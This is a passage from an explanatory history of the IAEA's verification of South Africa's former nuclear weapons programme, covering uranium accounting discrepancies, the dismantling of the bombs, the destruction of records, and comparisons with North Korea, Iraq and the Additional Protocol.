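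Cochran's figures show how much this mattered. The AEC put the average at 0.456%, with a standard deviation of 0.071 percentage points. He learned from unnamed sources that the AEC estimated the total mass of tails at 370,643 kilograms. Multiplying that by 0.456% gives about 1,690 kilograms of uranium-235 in the waste, more than twice his estimate for the HEU. Multiplying it by the standard deviation gives 263 kilograms, and two standard deviations, the usual range for 95% confidence, come to 526. The AEC itself published that last figure. (The abstract of Cochran's paper gives 256 kilograms, which is close to one standard deviation rather than two.)

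An uncertainty of 526 kilograms is 21 significant quantities. Even if the balance had closed exactly, these measurements could not have ruled out a hidden stock large enough for several bombs.

The material balance did not close exactly. In September 1992 the IAEA reported an apparent discrepancy at the Y-plant and suggested that poor accounting for the tails might explain it. Neither that report nor the one a year later gives the size of the discrepancy. The only public figure is Cochran's inference from the AEC's disclosure in July 1993 that the 526-kilogram uncertainty was more than five times the "actual discrepancy". It follows, as Cochran reasoned, that the discrepancy was under 105 kilograms. He thought it was probably also above 88, since otherwise the AEC would have described the uncertainty as more than six times as large. This lower limit depends on a guess about how officials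 choose their words, as he concedes in a note. The IAEA had been working on the discrepancy for months by July 1993, so these limits may not apply to the one it reported in 1992.

If the gap was in that range, it corresponded to about two of South Africa's bombs. It would have disappeared if the true average of the tails was about 0.48% instead of 0.456%, a correction of well under one standard deviation. The AEC favored this explanation, which was plausible, but Cochran objected that a better measurement could just as easily have lowered the average and widened the gap. He recommended that the IAEA or the United States accept a South African offer to measure the tails more accurately. The IAEA did analyze many samples of depleted uranium, but neither of its reports mentions a complete remeasurement of the cylinders.

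Some depleted uranium had left the AEC's main stores. Kelley writes that inspectors visiting the Somchem ammunition plant in 1993 discovered that the AEC had been casting and machining uranium alloys for armor-piercing weapons. An ARMSCOR guide and the foreign ministry had known nothing about it. The AEC kept records only of enriched uranium, so nobody could say exactly how much metal was involved, or whether it came from the Y-plant or from imports. Small quantities would hardly affect the balance, because it takes about 5.5 tonnes of tails at 0.456% to contain one significant quantity of uranium-235.

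### Thousands of drums on a hill

The uranium counted as on hand included uranium in waste. During fifteen years of operation, uranium had settled on filters and other parts, which the AEC had put into drums and stacked on a hill, probably the store at Pelindaba that its declaration lists as Radiation Hill. In the PNNL transcript, Demetrius recalled thousands of drums containing depleted uranium, uranium of various other enrichments, pieces of equipment and filters.

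The inspectors could measure a random sample of drums instead of all of them, since a sample gives a fair estimate of the total if every drum has the same chance of selection. This was hard to arrange on the hill, because the drum selected might be the last one in the last row, behind all the others, and there were cobras and pythons among the drums. Demetrius said that people did the best they could and were aiming for a rough estimate.

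Errors in rough estimates add up across thousands of drums. In a hypothetical case with 5,000 drums, an average error of 5 grams of uranium-235 per drum comes to 25 kilograms, or one significant quantity. If the operators stacked the drums in order of age and only those at the front are measured, inspectors will learn little about the early years, even from a larger sample taken the same way.

### How the gap narrowed in 1993

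Members of the team made four more visits between the two reports. They re-examined particular periods of operation and the shutdowns between them, and questioned AEC staff about what they found. In September 1993 the IAEA reported that the resulting clarifications had substantially reduced the Y-plant's discrepancy. It said that, given the normal uncertainty of such data, it was now "reasonable to conclude" that the products and tails were consistent with the feed.

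The team had also completed its capacity assessment, using many thousands of operating records. It had studied technical reports from the plant's working life on what reduced its output, including chemical losses specific to this mixture of gases and to the materials the plant was built from. The agency concluded that the amount of HEU the plant could have produced was consistent with the amount South Africa had declared.

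The capacity assessment probably deserves more weight than the balance. The balance could have revealed a single missing significant quantity only if the IAEA had cut the AEC's stated uncertainty about twentyfold, which it never claimed to have done. But outsiders cannot check either result, because the IAEA published no production figure, no final gap and no margin of error for the plant's capacity. The explanation for lost output also relied on AEC documents, though AEC staff had written them years before anyone expected to show them to an inspector.

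Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, explains the 1993 result differently in the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. He attributes the agreement between possible production and declared stock to "tallying up prior unreported HEUs" from the weapons program. On this account, the discrepancy disappeared because South Africa disclosed the program in March 1993, which let inspectors add the bomb uranium to the total.

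The IAEA account contradicts this explanation, although the timing fits and adding HEU to the product side would shrink a positive gap. The agency's audit found that all the weapons HEU was back at the AEC and under safeguards when the agreement took effect in September 1991. South Africa's initial report therefore already included the bomb uranium. The 1993 report compares the plant's capacity with the amount in that initial report, mentions no later addition, and attributes the narrower gap to consultations and re-examined records. The follow-up to the completeness check was also under way before de Klerk's speech, which is why two inspectors were at the AEC that day.

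Heinonen may have meant a weaker claim, which is true. After the speech, the inspectors could compare the AEC's accounts with ARMSCOR's records of the HEU it had received and returned. The disclosure gave them more evidence about uranium that South Africa had already declared.

### The Z-plant

The team had found another apparent discrepancy at the Z-plant, the larger plant that made LEU for Koeberg. The AEC began commissioning the plant in June 1984 and had it in full operation from August 1988, with long interruptions during 1990. By September 1993 the IAEA had not resolved the discrepancy. It had given the work lower priority and planned to combine it with routine inspections.

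That order of work made sense because missing LEU would have been dangerous mainly as feed for the Y-plant, which stopped making HEU in November 1989. Cochran notes that the AEC had configured the Z-plant so that it could not enrich uranium beyond 5%. The two plants had been in full production together for only about fifteen months.

In 1992 the IAEA had suggested that this gap, like the one at the Y-plant, might come from the accounting system, because the measurements of the time were so uncertain. A plant could create such a gap by recording the same uranium-235 content for every waste drum instead of measuring each one. To use invented figures, if it recorded 100 grams for each of 1,000 drums that actually held 130, 30 kilograms would appear to be missing although nothing had left the site. Inspectors can check the standard figure by measuring some of the drums.

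### How much HEU there was

South Africa has never published how much highly enriched uranium it made. Its officials argued in 1993 that publishing a figure would not serve non-proliferation, because all the material was in one place. Cochran was not persuaded, because the officials had already revealed that the store held enough for at least six bombs.

Cochran based his own estimate on the tails. Natural uranium contains 0.711% uranium-235 and the tails 0.456%, so each tonne of tails means that about 2.55 kilograms of uranium-235 went into a product. From the 371 tonnes of tails, he subtracted what the plant had discharged while starting up and the share from making reactor fuel. That left about 295 tonnes from making weapons-related HEU, which corresponds to 758 kilograms of uranium-235 in the product. He then deducted the gap he had inferred and estimated that South Africa had declared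 about 662 kilograms, equivalent to 735 kilograms of 90% HEU, give or take 53.

The margin of 53 kilograms understates the uncertainty in Cochran's estimate. It covers his uncertainty about how much of the tails to assign to start-up and reactor fuel, but not the much larger uncertainty about the tails' enrichment, which he gives separately as the 526 kilograms. His estimate is best read as showing that the plant probably made several hundred kilograms.

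If each gun-type device needed as much as 60 kilograms of 90% HEU, the six bombs and the unfinished seventh would have taken 420 kilograms, and the remaining HEU would have been enough for five more. Yet the AEC maintained that it had barely enough for six. Cochran suggested that the surplus was probably less enriched than the designers wanted, though probably still usable in a bomb. The plant also made 45% enriched uranium for SAFARI-1, which is consistent with this explanation, but outsiders cannot confirm it without figures for the separate batches.

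Later figures describe the remaining stock rather than the Y-plant's total output. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019), a research institute in California, put the national stock at several hundred kilograms and noted that South Africa had used some of it for reactor fuel and medical isotopes. *US unease about nuclear weapons fuel*, a *Washington Post* investigation by Birch and Smith (2015), reported that about 220 kilograms (485 pounds) of the former weapons uranium remained. That equals the weight of four cores like the one in the first bomb.

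Nuclear archaeology is the reconstruction of past production from physical traces and old records. South Africa is still its main practical test for uranium. VERTIC (2021), a London organization that studies how to verify treaties, described the case as the only practical experience of trying to verify how much material an enrichment program had produced outside safeguards. The description appeared in its announcement of a workshop, held with the University of the Witwatersrand, on whether the verification had provided sufficient assurance.

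A new investigation could not measure the performance of the Y-plant's upper stages, because the AEC had removed them before the first team arrived. It could still measure the tails, as long as the cylinders exist and nobody has reused their contents. A laboratory could heat each cylinder until the uranium hexafluoride melts, mix it and measure it properly, which would reduce the largest uncertainty in the balance. This would not detect HEU made from unrecorded feed if the operators had also hidden the tails. The operating logs are still the main evidence on whether that happened.

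## Confirming that the weapons had been dismantled

IAEA inspectors had been checking whether South Africa had declared all its uranium. After de Klerk's speech of 24 March 1993, they also had to establish whether the country had dismantled six bombs and the pieces of a seventh, none of which any outsider had seen. Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos wrote in the *IAEA Bulletin* in 1995 that the announcement had complicated the mission. Demetrius Perricos, who led the team, recalled in the PNNL transcript that its members had never seen a nuclear weapon and did not know what one consisted of.

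In 1993, the inspectors had to reconstruct the dismantlement from ingots, cut-up steel and paper records. If they had come in early 1990, they could have counted the devices in the vault, watched workers remove each core and followed the metal to the furnace.

It isn't certain when workers took the bombs apart. Stumpf, who chaired the committee of AEC, ARMSCOR and defense force officials that ran the dismantling, said that work on the first device began in July 1990 and that the job was essentially complete by the end of June 1991. But Kelley writes that only the HEU came out in 1991. On his account, the rest of each bomb stayed intact at the Circle in case the government wanted to restart the program, and officials decided to break the weapons up only in 1993. Kelley is not fully consistent, since he also describes the program as dismantled months before the inspectors came. But in April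 1993 the IAEA found the destruction of components "nearly completed", so some of it was still unfinished almost two years after Stumpf's date. Stumpf may have been thinking mainly of the cores. A bomb cannot explode without its core, but an intact barrel, casing and firing system would have saved a later government a lot of work in rebuilding it.

### Seven objectives and three visits

The IAEA set the team these objectives:

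- to gain assurance that all nuclear material from the weapons program was back in peaceful use and under safeguards;
- to judge whether ARMSCOR had destroyed the weapon-specific parts and equipment, and had closed its workshops and laboratories or converted them to peaceful work;
- to learn how South Africa had dismantled the bombs and destroyed the design information, and what principles it had followed;
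- to assess whether the South African account of the program's dates and scope was correct and complete;
- to agree on a way to make the Kalahari test shafts useless, and to watch workers do it;
- to visit the program's former sites and confirm that nobody was using them for weapons;
- to discuss how the agency could stay confident that the capability would not return.

Only the first objective clearly fell under the safeguards agreement, which covers nuclear material. For most of the others, the team depended on South Africa's invitation. Kelley stresses that the inspectors could observe and report but had no authority to order corrections.

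After briefly seeing the Circle the day after the speech, the team visited three times, from 22 April to 4 May, 3 to 11 June and 9 to 13 August. (Kelley gives slightly shorter visits within these dates.) About a dozen people went each time, and most of them worked on the uranium accounts. According to Kelley, most of the inspectors had come from the IAEA's work in Iraq, where officials had lied to them for almost two years, and they expected the same in South Africa. The South Africans had watched the agency destroy buildings and expensive equipment in Iraq and did not want the same treatment. The tension lasted only a day or two.

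### Who could see the designs

The IAEA could not let most of its inspectors learn how the bombs worked. Its staff come from many countries, most of them without nuclear weapons, and the agency tries to prevent the spread of those weapons. Kelley, an engineer from the US weapons program, was the only IAEA employee with a full weapons clearance from his own government. He conducted every interview in which South Africans revealed design details, and a cleared Russian contractor helped him in June. Inspectors from countries without nuclear weapons examined buildings, equipment and materials that revealed no design details. Kelley says some of these inspectors tried aggressively to find out more.

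His clearance also barred him from sharing weapon designs with the IAEA, so he wrote a statement for Blix, the director general, that summarized his findings without the details. Blix had to accept it largely on trust, because almost nobody on his staff could have checked the reasoning.

Kelley estimates that investigating the weapons took about 30 person-days in the field, compared with hundreds for the uranium. The three visits lasted 27 days in total, so this is roughly one specialist working throughout. That was probably enough for seven crude devices of one basic type, with hosts who answered questions. A larger or more varied arsenal would need far more people with security clearances, and Kelley recommends keeping a group of them on standby.

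Perricos described the arrangement differently in the PNNL transcript. He said the South Africans did not want weapons experts to see their design, so they agreed that he could go through the papers himself with one companion from a nuclear-weapon state. The papers were in Afrikaans, which he couldn't read, so with Blix's permission he took Sven Thorstenson, a Norwegian who had lived for years in a Dutch-speaking part of Belgium and could follow Afrikaans. The two accounts are compatible if Kelley assessed the design while Perricos and Thorstenson checked the paperwork. Even so, the secrecy rule was looser in practice than Kelley's account suggests, because the two men spent about four days in a vault with papers listing what had gone into each bomb.

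### Following the HEU back to the AEC

The team's most important check concerned the HEU. The AEC had recorded the HEU that it sent to ARMSCOR. ARMSCOR had kept dismantling records for the HEU parts of the weapons, in enough detail for inspectors to match them with the AEC's accounts. Since the Circle held no HEU by the time the safeguards agreement took effect, the comparison was simple:

HEU sent to the Circle = HEU returned to the AEC + losses in melting and machining

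ARMSCOR had also used the Circle to process enriched uranium for SAFARI-1 fuel, an alloy of uranium and aluminum. The team audited the transfers of this uranium separately, because otherwise someone could have explained missing weapons HEU as reactor fuel. The IAEA concluded that all the enriched uranium for the fuel, as well as all the weapons HEU, was back at the AEC when the agreement took effect.

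This audit could reveal a missing bomb much more easily than the Y-plant's uranium-235 balance could, because solid metal is easy to weigh. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the AEC sent 400 kilograms of HEU to the Circle and 1% of it ended up as dust, turnings or residue in crucibles. The two sets of records would differ by only 4 kilograms, so a missing 55-kilogram core would be obvious.

The two organizations had also kept their records separately, so a forger would have had to alter both sets. But the audit could not detect HEU that the AEC had never recorded. To check for that, the inspectors relied on their estimate of how much HEU the Y-plant could have made.

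ARMSCOR had also destroyed some evidence by melting the cores into ingots. Nobody could tell from an ingot's shape which bomb it came from, or whether it had been a bomb part at all. The inspectors could measure the uranium's quantity and enrichment, but they relied on records for its history.

South Africa had appointed its own auditor, Wynand Mouton, a retired physics professor, while the work was still secret. Stumpf said Mouton audited the entire process, but according to Kelley, Mouton largely confined himself to the removal of the HEU and its return to the AEC, which Kelley thinks went well. Mouton did not oversee the destruction of the technical documents or the other parts. Kelley calls the destruction of the parts haphazard. Mouton was independent of the engineers, but the president had chosen him, and he did not answer to anyone outside the country.

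### Logbooks and part numbers

ARMSCOR's engineers sorted the non-nuclear parts by how much each revealed about the design. They broke some down into raw material or harmless pieces, cut up and melted others, and detonated the explosive ones. For the deliverable bombs, they kept only short handwritten lists of the systems they had removed.

They also kept a "build-history" logbook for each completed weapon and for the experimental devices. Kelley says the manufacturing files covered dates, departures from the specification, maintenance and destruction, and that the Circle preserved them so that outsiders could see the program had been real. The team compared the logbooks with the dismantling lists. It then looked up the identification numbers on the surviving parts, which Perricos said allowed it to trace a part to a particular bomb. The IAEA found the numbers consistent with the records.

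This was good evidence that the parts came from the declared bombs. It would have been hard to fake in 1993, because someone would have had to invent years of repairs and production faults for each device and then stamp matching numbers on scrap metal.

The comparison was less useful for ruling out a bomb that South Africa had not declared. If ARMSCOR had built an eighth device and removed its logbook, the remaining parts and logbooks would still have matched. Part numbers might have exposed the omission, for example if a part was numbered 9 in a series that should have ended at 7, but the IAEA did not report whether ARMSCOR had numbered its parts in an unbroken series. The uranium records gave better protection against this kind of omission, because an extra bomb would have needed its own HEU.

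### Workshops, vaults and machine tools

At the Circle, the team saw the vaults that had held the six bombs and the uranium for a seventh, the cells for testing explosives, and the stripped HEU workshops. The team also visited an ammunition depot at Roedtan, which had a vault built for bombs, and an abandoned coal mine at Witbank that had temporarily housed the first device. The Advena laboratories, near the Circle, were meant for more advanced weapons, and ARMSCOR was just finishing them when the program ended.

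South Africa provided a provisional list of sites, and the team added others. According to Kelley, a small bunker on an artillery range near Potchefstroom was one of the few facilities the agency discovered in 1993. ARMSCOR engineers had used it to study implosion, a design in which explosives squeeze the uranium from all sides, so that a bomb needs less of it. In their largest experiment, they surrounded an aluminum ball with explosive, but they never found the ball afterward. The experiment used no nuclear material, but Kelley dates it to 1990, which shows that some weapons research continued after the government stopped producing weapons in November 1989.

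The unexpected HEU from a firing site, mentioned earlier, also came from Potchefstroom. The inspectors had taken a metal fragment there instead of soil, because the natural uranium in soil would have hidden the traces they were looking for. After a laboratory found HEU on the fragment, the inspectors asked the South Africans how they had made the parts for the experiment, without saying why. The South Africans answered that the Circle had machined them on the same lathes as the bomb cores. Their answer was more convincing because they hadn't known what they had to explain. The HEU audit also supported it, since it had found no missing metal that someone could have used in a secret experiment.

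The lathes and other machine tools needed a different kind of check, because a machine that shapes a bomb core can also shape ordinary parts, and South Africa had cleaned its tools for commercial work. Inspectors destroyed such equipment in Iraq, but in South Africa, Perricos recalled, they agreed that its owners could distribute it among other factories, and then went around to confirm that it was being used for peaceful work. Some tools went to Pretoria Metal Pressings, an ARMSCOR company next door to Advena that also took on some key staff.

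An inspector who finds a lathe cutting civilian parts learns only how it is being used that day. Regular visits make misuse riskier but can't show what happens between them. The IAEA continued the checks until 2004, when a special mission inspected the equipment again, interviewed staff and revisited the main sites. Kelley thinks it was right to stop then, because the safeguards agreement did not require the visits and the agency could use its resources better elsewhere.

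### What counted as destroyed

The team had to decide how badly damaged a part must be before it counted as destroyed. The IAEA adopted a definition with three conditions: nobody should still be able to measure or reproduce the part's critical dimensions, nobody should be able to recognize what it was for, and restoring it should be no faster or cheaper than designing or building a new one. The agency joined the conditions with "or", so it is unclear whether a part had to meet all of them or only one.

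ARMSCOR sawed its steel gun barrels into lengths. Nobody could safely fire a projectile through a sawn barrel again. Welding it back together to withstand the pressure would probably cost more than making a new one, so a sawn barrel meets the condition on cost and speed. But anyone with a caliper could measure its bore, which gives the diameter of the uranium projectile, and an engineer would recognize the pieces as parts of a gun. It therefore fails the other two conditions.

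The team evidently wanted more than the lenient reading required. It recommended that South Africa completely destroy any remaining part, photograph or drawing that could reveal the core's design or important dimensions. By that standard, a sawn barrel should be melted down, and so should the tamper pieces, dense blocks of tungsten and copper that surrounded the uranium and held it together a little longer during the explosion. An intact tamper piece can reveal the shape of the uranium next to it, but Kelley says ARMSCOR had only put the pieces into storage.

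The condition on cost and speed measures how much of a head start the remains would give someone, not how far a country is from a bomb. If the engineers still have their drawings and tools, they can make a new barrel quickly and cheaply, so the sawn one would save them little time or money. It then passes the test more easily, even though the country could rearm sooner.

South African officials said they had made the computerized test equipment useless by destroying its programs. But a single surviving copy of the programs would make the equipment usable again with little effort, just as a single surviving copy of a deleted AI model would restore the model.

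### Filling the Kalahari shafts

The IAEA and South Africa similarly agreed that reopening the two test shafts had to be more difficult or more expensive than building new ones. ARMSCOR drew up a plan that included suggestions from the inspectors and began work in June 1993. After some practical difficulties, workers completed the job between 26 and 30 July while IAEA inspectors watched. The workers filled the shafts with sand and plugged them with reinforced concrete at several depths. Perricos remembered dropping in "whatever we could find". Members of the IAEA team returned on 11 August and agreed that the shafts were useless.

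An example with invented costs shows why the concrete plugs mattered. Suppose drilling a new shaft costs 100 units and removing loose sand from an old one costs 30. A shaft filled only with sand would be far cheaper to reopen than to replace. If each plug adds another 25 units, three plugs raise the total to 105, which makes drilling a new shaft cheaper.

This was the only part of the dismantling that outsiders saw from beginning to end, so no one had to reconstruct it from records. A year earlier, inspectors had stood in a shed over one of the shafts and had not reported the shaft.

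### The missing records

No one could tell the team how much natural and depleted uranium the program had used. The AEC and ARMSCOR said they had kept no records of such transfers because they regarded the uranium as ordinary metal of little value. The inspectors measured what had been returned and found that it agreed with summary records, but they had no figure for how much had been sent out, so a shortfall would have been hard to notice. The IAEA reported no indication that "substantial amounts" were unaccounted for, but this is weak reassurance. The danger was small, however, because at the ratio of 194 to 1 worked out earlier, a missing tonne of natural uranium would yield only about 5 kilograms of 80% HEU, and only in a working enrichment plant.

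South Africa also had no records of how it had dismantled the demonstration device or the experimental devices that preceded the production models. The HEU audit covered the demonstration device's uranium, but for its barrel, casing and other parts, the team had to rely on what it was told and on whatever pieces remained.

The largest gap was in the program's classified documents. De Klerk ordered their destruction on 17 March 1993, and officials finished on 23 March, the day before his speech. The dismantling plan of July 1990 had already called for destroying design information, but the final round came just before the IAEA could ask to see anything. The CIA recorded South Africa's claim that it had already destroyed all the program's components, drawings and computer software, but in April the inspectors found that some parts, photographs and drawings still existed.

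Some technical knowledge probably survived as well. Kelley writes that the engineers responsible for the destruction paid little or no attention to computer codes and spent little time on the AEC's files, although the AEC had done the program's early physics. Staff also rewrote some documents for commercial use, leaving out the secret parts. A sales brochure for one of Advena's milling machines showed a drawing of a part from the implosion work, without identifying it.

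### Destroying designs or keeping evidence

Perricos argued for destroying the records because a country that keeps them is "ready to do it all over again". South Africa's engineers were losing their jobs and its government was about to change, so a set of bomb drawings could have ended up anywhere. The team advised South Africa to keep the archive records for three months in case more questions arose, then destroy them. Perricos was probably describing this destruction in the PNNL transcript when he recalled following trucks full of program papers into the desert and seeing them burn. He admitted that nobody could guarantee there were no copies.

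Kelley drew the opposite lesson, that nobody should destroy evidence before inspectors can analyze it thoroughly. Because South Africa destroyed its weapons first, he writes, the agency had to depend on circumstantial, secondary data. Some inspectors in Iraq made the same mistake. They asked about a building they had blown up, and the Iraqis replied that the inspectors must have known what it was if they had destroyed it.

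Kelley has the better argument on timing, though Perricos was right that the designs should not stay in circulation. To work out how many bombs a country built and what became of them, inspectors need dates, part numbers, weights, budgets and meeting minutes. These are mostly in different papers from the dimensions and physics calculations that a bomb designer needs. South Africa could have locked up everything for a few months, let inspectors copy the records they needed and then burned the drawings in front of them. The extra risk would have been modest because gun-type weapons are, by Kelley's account, fairly easy to design.

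The order of events also matters because South Africa decided which papers the inspectors would see. The logbooks were valuable evidence, but ARMSCOR had chosen to keep them, and a government hiding one bomb would also have kept the logbooks for the bombs it declared. Inspectors can trust records much more if the state has had no chance to sort through them beforehand.

Two later cases show how sensitive material can be kept safe without being destroyed. When Libya gave up its nuclear program in 2003, the IAEA's director general at first wanted inspectors to destroy its weapon drawings on the spot, but came to see them as legal evidence and agreed to send them to a nuclear-weapon state. In Iraq the same year, French specialists made two exact copies of company hard drives and left one with the Iraqis under an IAEA seal, so that either side could verify that the other had changed nothing.

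### The IAEA's own files

After South Africa burned its records, the IAEA's notes became the main evidence of what the inspectors had seen. Kelley writes that Blix ordered the findings kept inside the agency, so team members handed their papers to the team leader, and the safeguards department kept them locked up. Over the following years, offices moved and people retired. By 2004 the agency could find almost none of the detailed records, photographs and supporting papers, and a clerk later destroyed the few that resurfaced.

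Perricos described a different hiding place in the PNNL transcript, saying that the notes from the cross-check went to Blix, who had an assistant put them in a safe. They seem to have passed from one director general to the next, but Perricos did not know what had become of them. He may have meant a smaller, more sensitive set of papers than the daily files Kelley describes. If so, part of the evidence may still exist.

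The files were kept secret to protect them, so no government held a second copy. Kelley notes that the agency itself has little to train new inspectors with if another country gives up its bombs. The mission that rechecked the equipment in 2004 could hardly have looked up what inspectors had recorded eleven years earlier. The IAEA's 1993 public account has eleven pages and two annexes, and it covers the uranium accounting as well as the weapons. Outsiders now know most of what the inspectors did from day to day only through the memories of the few who have spoken about it.

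## Deciding when a declaration can be accepted as complete

Neither the IAEA nor its member states ever certified that South Africa's declaration was complete. IAEA staff reported what they had found, and changed their wording as the evidence improved. In September 1993 the IAEA General Conference took note of the latest report, which in diplomatic language means that it neither endorsed nor disputed the findings.

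### What the agency claimed

| Date | Subject | Key words | What the claim amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1992 | Lists of sites and nuclear material | "no evidence" that they were incomplete | The team found nothing missing in the places and papers it saw |
| September 1993 | HEU from the Y-plant | "reasonable to conclude" that possible and declared output were consistent | The declared amount fits a separate estimate, within some margin of error |
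| September 1993 | Sensitive weapon parts | "no indication" that any remained usable for weapons | Inspectors saw no sign of surviving parts |
| 2010 | All nuclear material in the country | "no indication" of diversion or of undeclared material | The agency judged the whole country, for that year |

"No evidence" describes the result of a search, and can be true even if the search had little chance of finding anything, as at Vastrap. "Reasonable to conclude" is a stronger claim by the IAEA because it is a judgment about the Y-plant itself. Showing that the plant could have made far more HEU than South Africa declared would have refuted it. "No indication" may be slightly stronger than "no evidence", since an indication can be a hint too weak to count as evidence. But the agency's reports on South Africa don't define either phrase, so readers shouldn't infer much from the difference.

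The weak point of the 1993 judgment is the word "consistent", which means little to an outsider without the margin of error, and the IAEA did not publish that margin. Suppose inspectors accept a balance unless measurement error alone would produce so large a gap less than one time in twenty. If the standard error is 10 kilograms of uranium-235, they raise the alarm at about 16 kilograms and have an 80% chance of catching a state that has hidden 25 kilograms, or one significant quantity. If the standard error is 50 kilograms, they raise the alarm at about 82 kilograms and have a 13% chance of catching the same state. In both cases, a state that escapes detection is judged "consistent".

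Kelley writes that the agency had officially finished verifying the correctness of the initial report by 1995, the year von Baeckmann and colleagues published their account. A finishing date makes sense for correctness. In August 1992, for example, inspectors checked the stocks at different sites almost simultaneously, which made it hard to move uranium from one site to another and have it counted twice. Verifying completeness has no natural end, because new information about a hidden site could always turn up.

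### North Korea's first declaration

The IAEA was checking North Korea's initial report during the same period. North Korea had joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. In May it declared about 90 grams of plutonium, about 1% of the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kilograms. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel, and a chemical plant has to dissolve the fuel to extract it. North Korea said it had done this only once, in a small operation using damaged fuel.

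A laboratory can work out when someone separated plutonium. One of its isotopes, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then builds up again from zero. After *t* years, the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is approximately

2<sup>*t*/14.3</sup> − 1

Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241, so the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 shows how long ago the plutonium was separated from spent fuel. The ratio is about 5% after one year and 16% after three. Inspectors wiped surfaces in North Korea's reprocessing plant and collected particles whose ages pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991, which a single operation could not explain. The plutonium also did not match the waste that should have come from the same operation.

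The samples showed that North Korea's account was false, but not whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. The waste might have settled the question, and US satellite images showed two undeclared sites that looked like waste stores. North Korea called them military sites and refused access. In February 1993 Blix requested a special inspection. Kelley finds only one other exception to the agency's reluctance to use that power, in Romania in 1992. North Korea refused again, and on 12 March, twelve days before de Klerk's speech, it announced that it would leave the NPT.

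In 1994 North Korea unloaded its reactor without letting IAEA inspectors set aside the fuel rods that would have revealed the reactor's operating history. An agreement with the United States later that year froze its plants, and the PNNL transcript describes verifying the freeze as a new activity for the IAEA. But monitoring an idle plant does not show what it produced earlier. By 2010 the IAEA was not carrying out any safeguards in North Korea and could not draw any conclusion about the country.

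### Poor records or a false account

The size of a discrepancy is a poor guide to whether a state is lying. If Cochran's inference was right, the gap at the Y-plant could have been around 100 kilograms of uranium-235, or four significant quantities, yet the IAEA eventually accepted South Africa's account. In North Korea, invisible particles were enough to refute the declaration.

The results of testing each state's explanation were more revealing. The AEC blamed its gap on poor measurement of the tails. If that was true, the records for the valuable HEU should have been sound and should have matched the feed registers and running times. They did match, and the gap shrank as inspectors examined more records. North Korea's explanation could also be tested, because plutonium from one operation should all have the same age. The samples had different ages, and North Korea then refused access,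 which prevented the inspectors from finding an innocent explanation.

Refusing access does not by itself prove guilt. South Africa withheld its suppliers' shipping documents and kept its missiles out of the inspection, but the inspectors could still check the uranium using the AEC's records and their own measurements. North Korea, by contrast, closed off the waste that would have been the best evidence of whether its declaration was complete. Friendly hosts do not prove that a state is honest either, as the shed at Vastrap had shown.

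Iraq shows that inspectors can be wrong in either direction. It had a comprehensive safeguards agreement from the 1970s, and inspectors checked what it declared while a fertilizer plant at Al Qaim secretly produced large amounts of yellowcake. Kelley writes that the United States knew this and the IAEA did not. He also thinks that after the 1991 war, the IAEA's own team would almost certainly not have discovered Iraq's enrichment plants without satellite images and American specialists. An audit of the declared facilities could have found every figure correct, because a separate hidden program need not take material from them.

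After the war, inspectors faced the opposite danger. Iraq's program had been gone since the early 1990s, but they could not get the case closed. In 1992 informants claimed that Iraq had buried HEU in graveyards. The claim made little technical sense, since Iraq had never mastered HEU production and inspectors had already accounted for its imported HEU. Yet people kept leaking such stories to the press as proof that the inspectors had not followed every lead, and no state can satisfy a standard that requires inspectors to disprove every rumor. Kelley recalls that as late as 2003 the United States pressed the team to say publicly that there were "unsettled issues", choosing minor ones that were unlikely ever to be resolved. He was the team's deputy leader and plainly resented this, but the occupation of Iraq bore out his view of the program.

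### How the cases led to wider powers

In 1993 the IAEA began a reform called Programme 93+2, which was meant to take two years. Iraq had shown that a state could build a parallel program away from its declared sites. North Korea had shown what sampling and satellite images could reveal, and how little the agency could do when a state refused a special inspection. South Africa had shown how much more inspectors could learn when a state offered old records and access beyond its legal duties. Perricos, who worked on all three cases, recalled in the PNNL transcript that the change came in stages and affected "technology and also ideology".

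The agency adopted some measures under its existing authority. The rest needed new legal consent from states, and in 1997 the agency's board approved the model Additional Protocol. States that accept it must report on their whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste. They must also report enrichment research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make certain equipment, including centrifuge parts. Inspectors can usually visit the places covered on 24 hours' notice, and sometimes on two hours' notice, and they can take environmental samples.

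A protocol would have entitled inspectors to much of what South Africa gave them voluntarily in 1992. For example, it would have required the country to declare the yellowcake plants and centrifuge workshops missing from its 1991 list. But the protocol does not let inspectors search wherever they like, and they still need some reason to look at a place the state has not mentioned.

IAEA safeguards also missed metal parts that a Malaysian company, Scomi Precision Engineering, made for Libya's secret centrifuge program, which became public in 2003. Kelley explains that safeguards missed the parts because they contained no nuclear material, and that Malaysian customs officers had no training to recognize them. Malaysia would have reported such production only if it had accepted a protocol requiring it to do so and its officials had understood what the factory was making.

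The Additional Protocol is voluntary, and the South African government still defends that. But its 2022 *Statement by South Africa* called the protocol an extremely important way to build confidence, especially in countries with advanced nuclear programs.

### Why the final judgment took until 2010

South Africa's foreign ministry expected to conclude a protocol during 2001, according to DIRCO's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*. Heinonen's Belfer Center chapter dates it to September 2002. Two years later, the IAEA ended its special checks on the former weapons sites and equipment. It drew its first "broader conclusion" about South Africa for 2010.

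The broader conclusion is the IAEA's finding that all nuclear material in a state remained in peaceful activities. The agency draws it only for states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. It must have found no indication that the state diverted declared material or had undeclared material or activities. The absence of such indications supports the conclusion only if the agency looked widely enough to have had a good chance of finding them, which is why it requires the protocol.

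In its statement for 2010, the IAEA concluded that Iran's declared nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities, but it could not conclude the same about all nuclear material in Iran. Checks on the declared material could support only the narrower conclusion.

In November 2011, Abdul Samad Minty, South Africa's governor on the IAEA's board, told the board that the agency had taken "nearly 18 years" to reach this conclusion about his country (*Statement by Ambassador Abdul Samad Minty*). He cited the delay to show how thorough inspections are and to argue against rushing to judge Iran. The figure exaggerates the time needed to evaluate the South African evidence. For about nine of those years the country had no protocol, so the agency could not have drawn the conclusion whatever its inspectors found. Kelley recalls that within six months the inspectors had a clear picture of the dismantled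 program and a reasonably complete one of the uranium.

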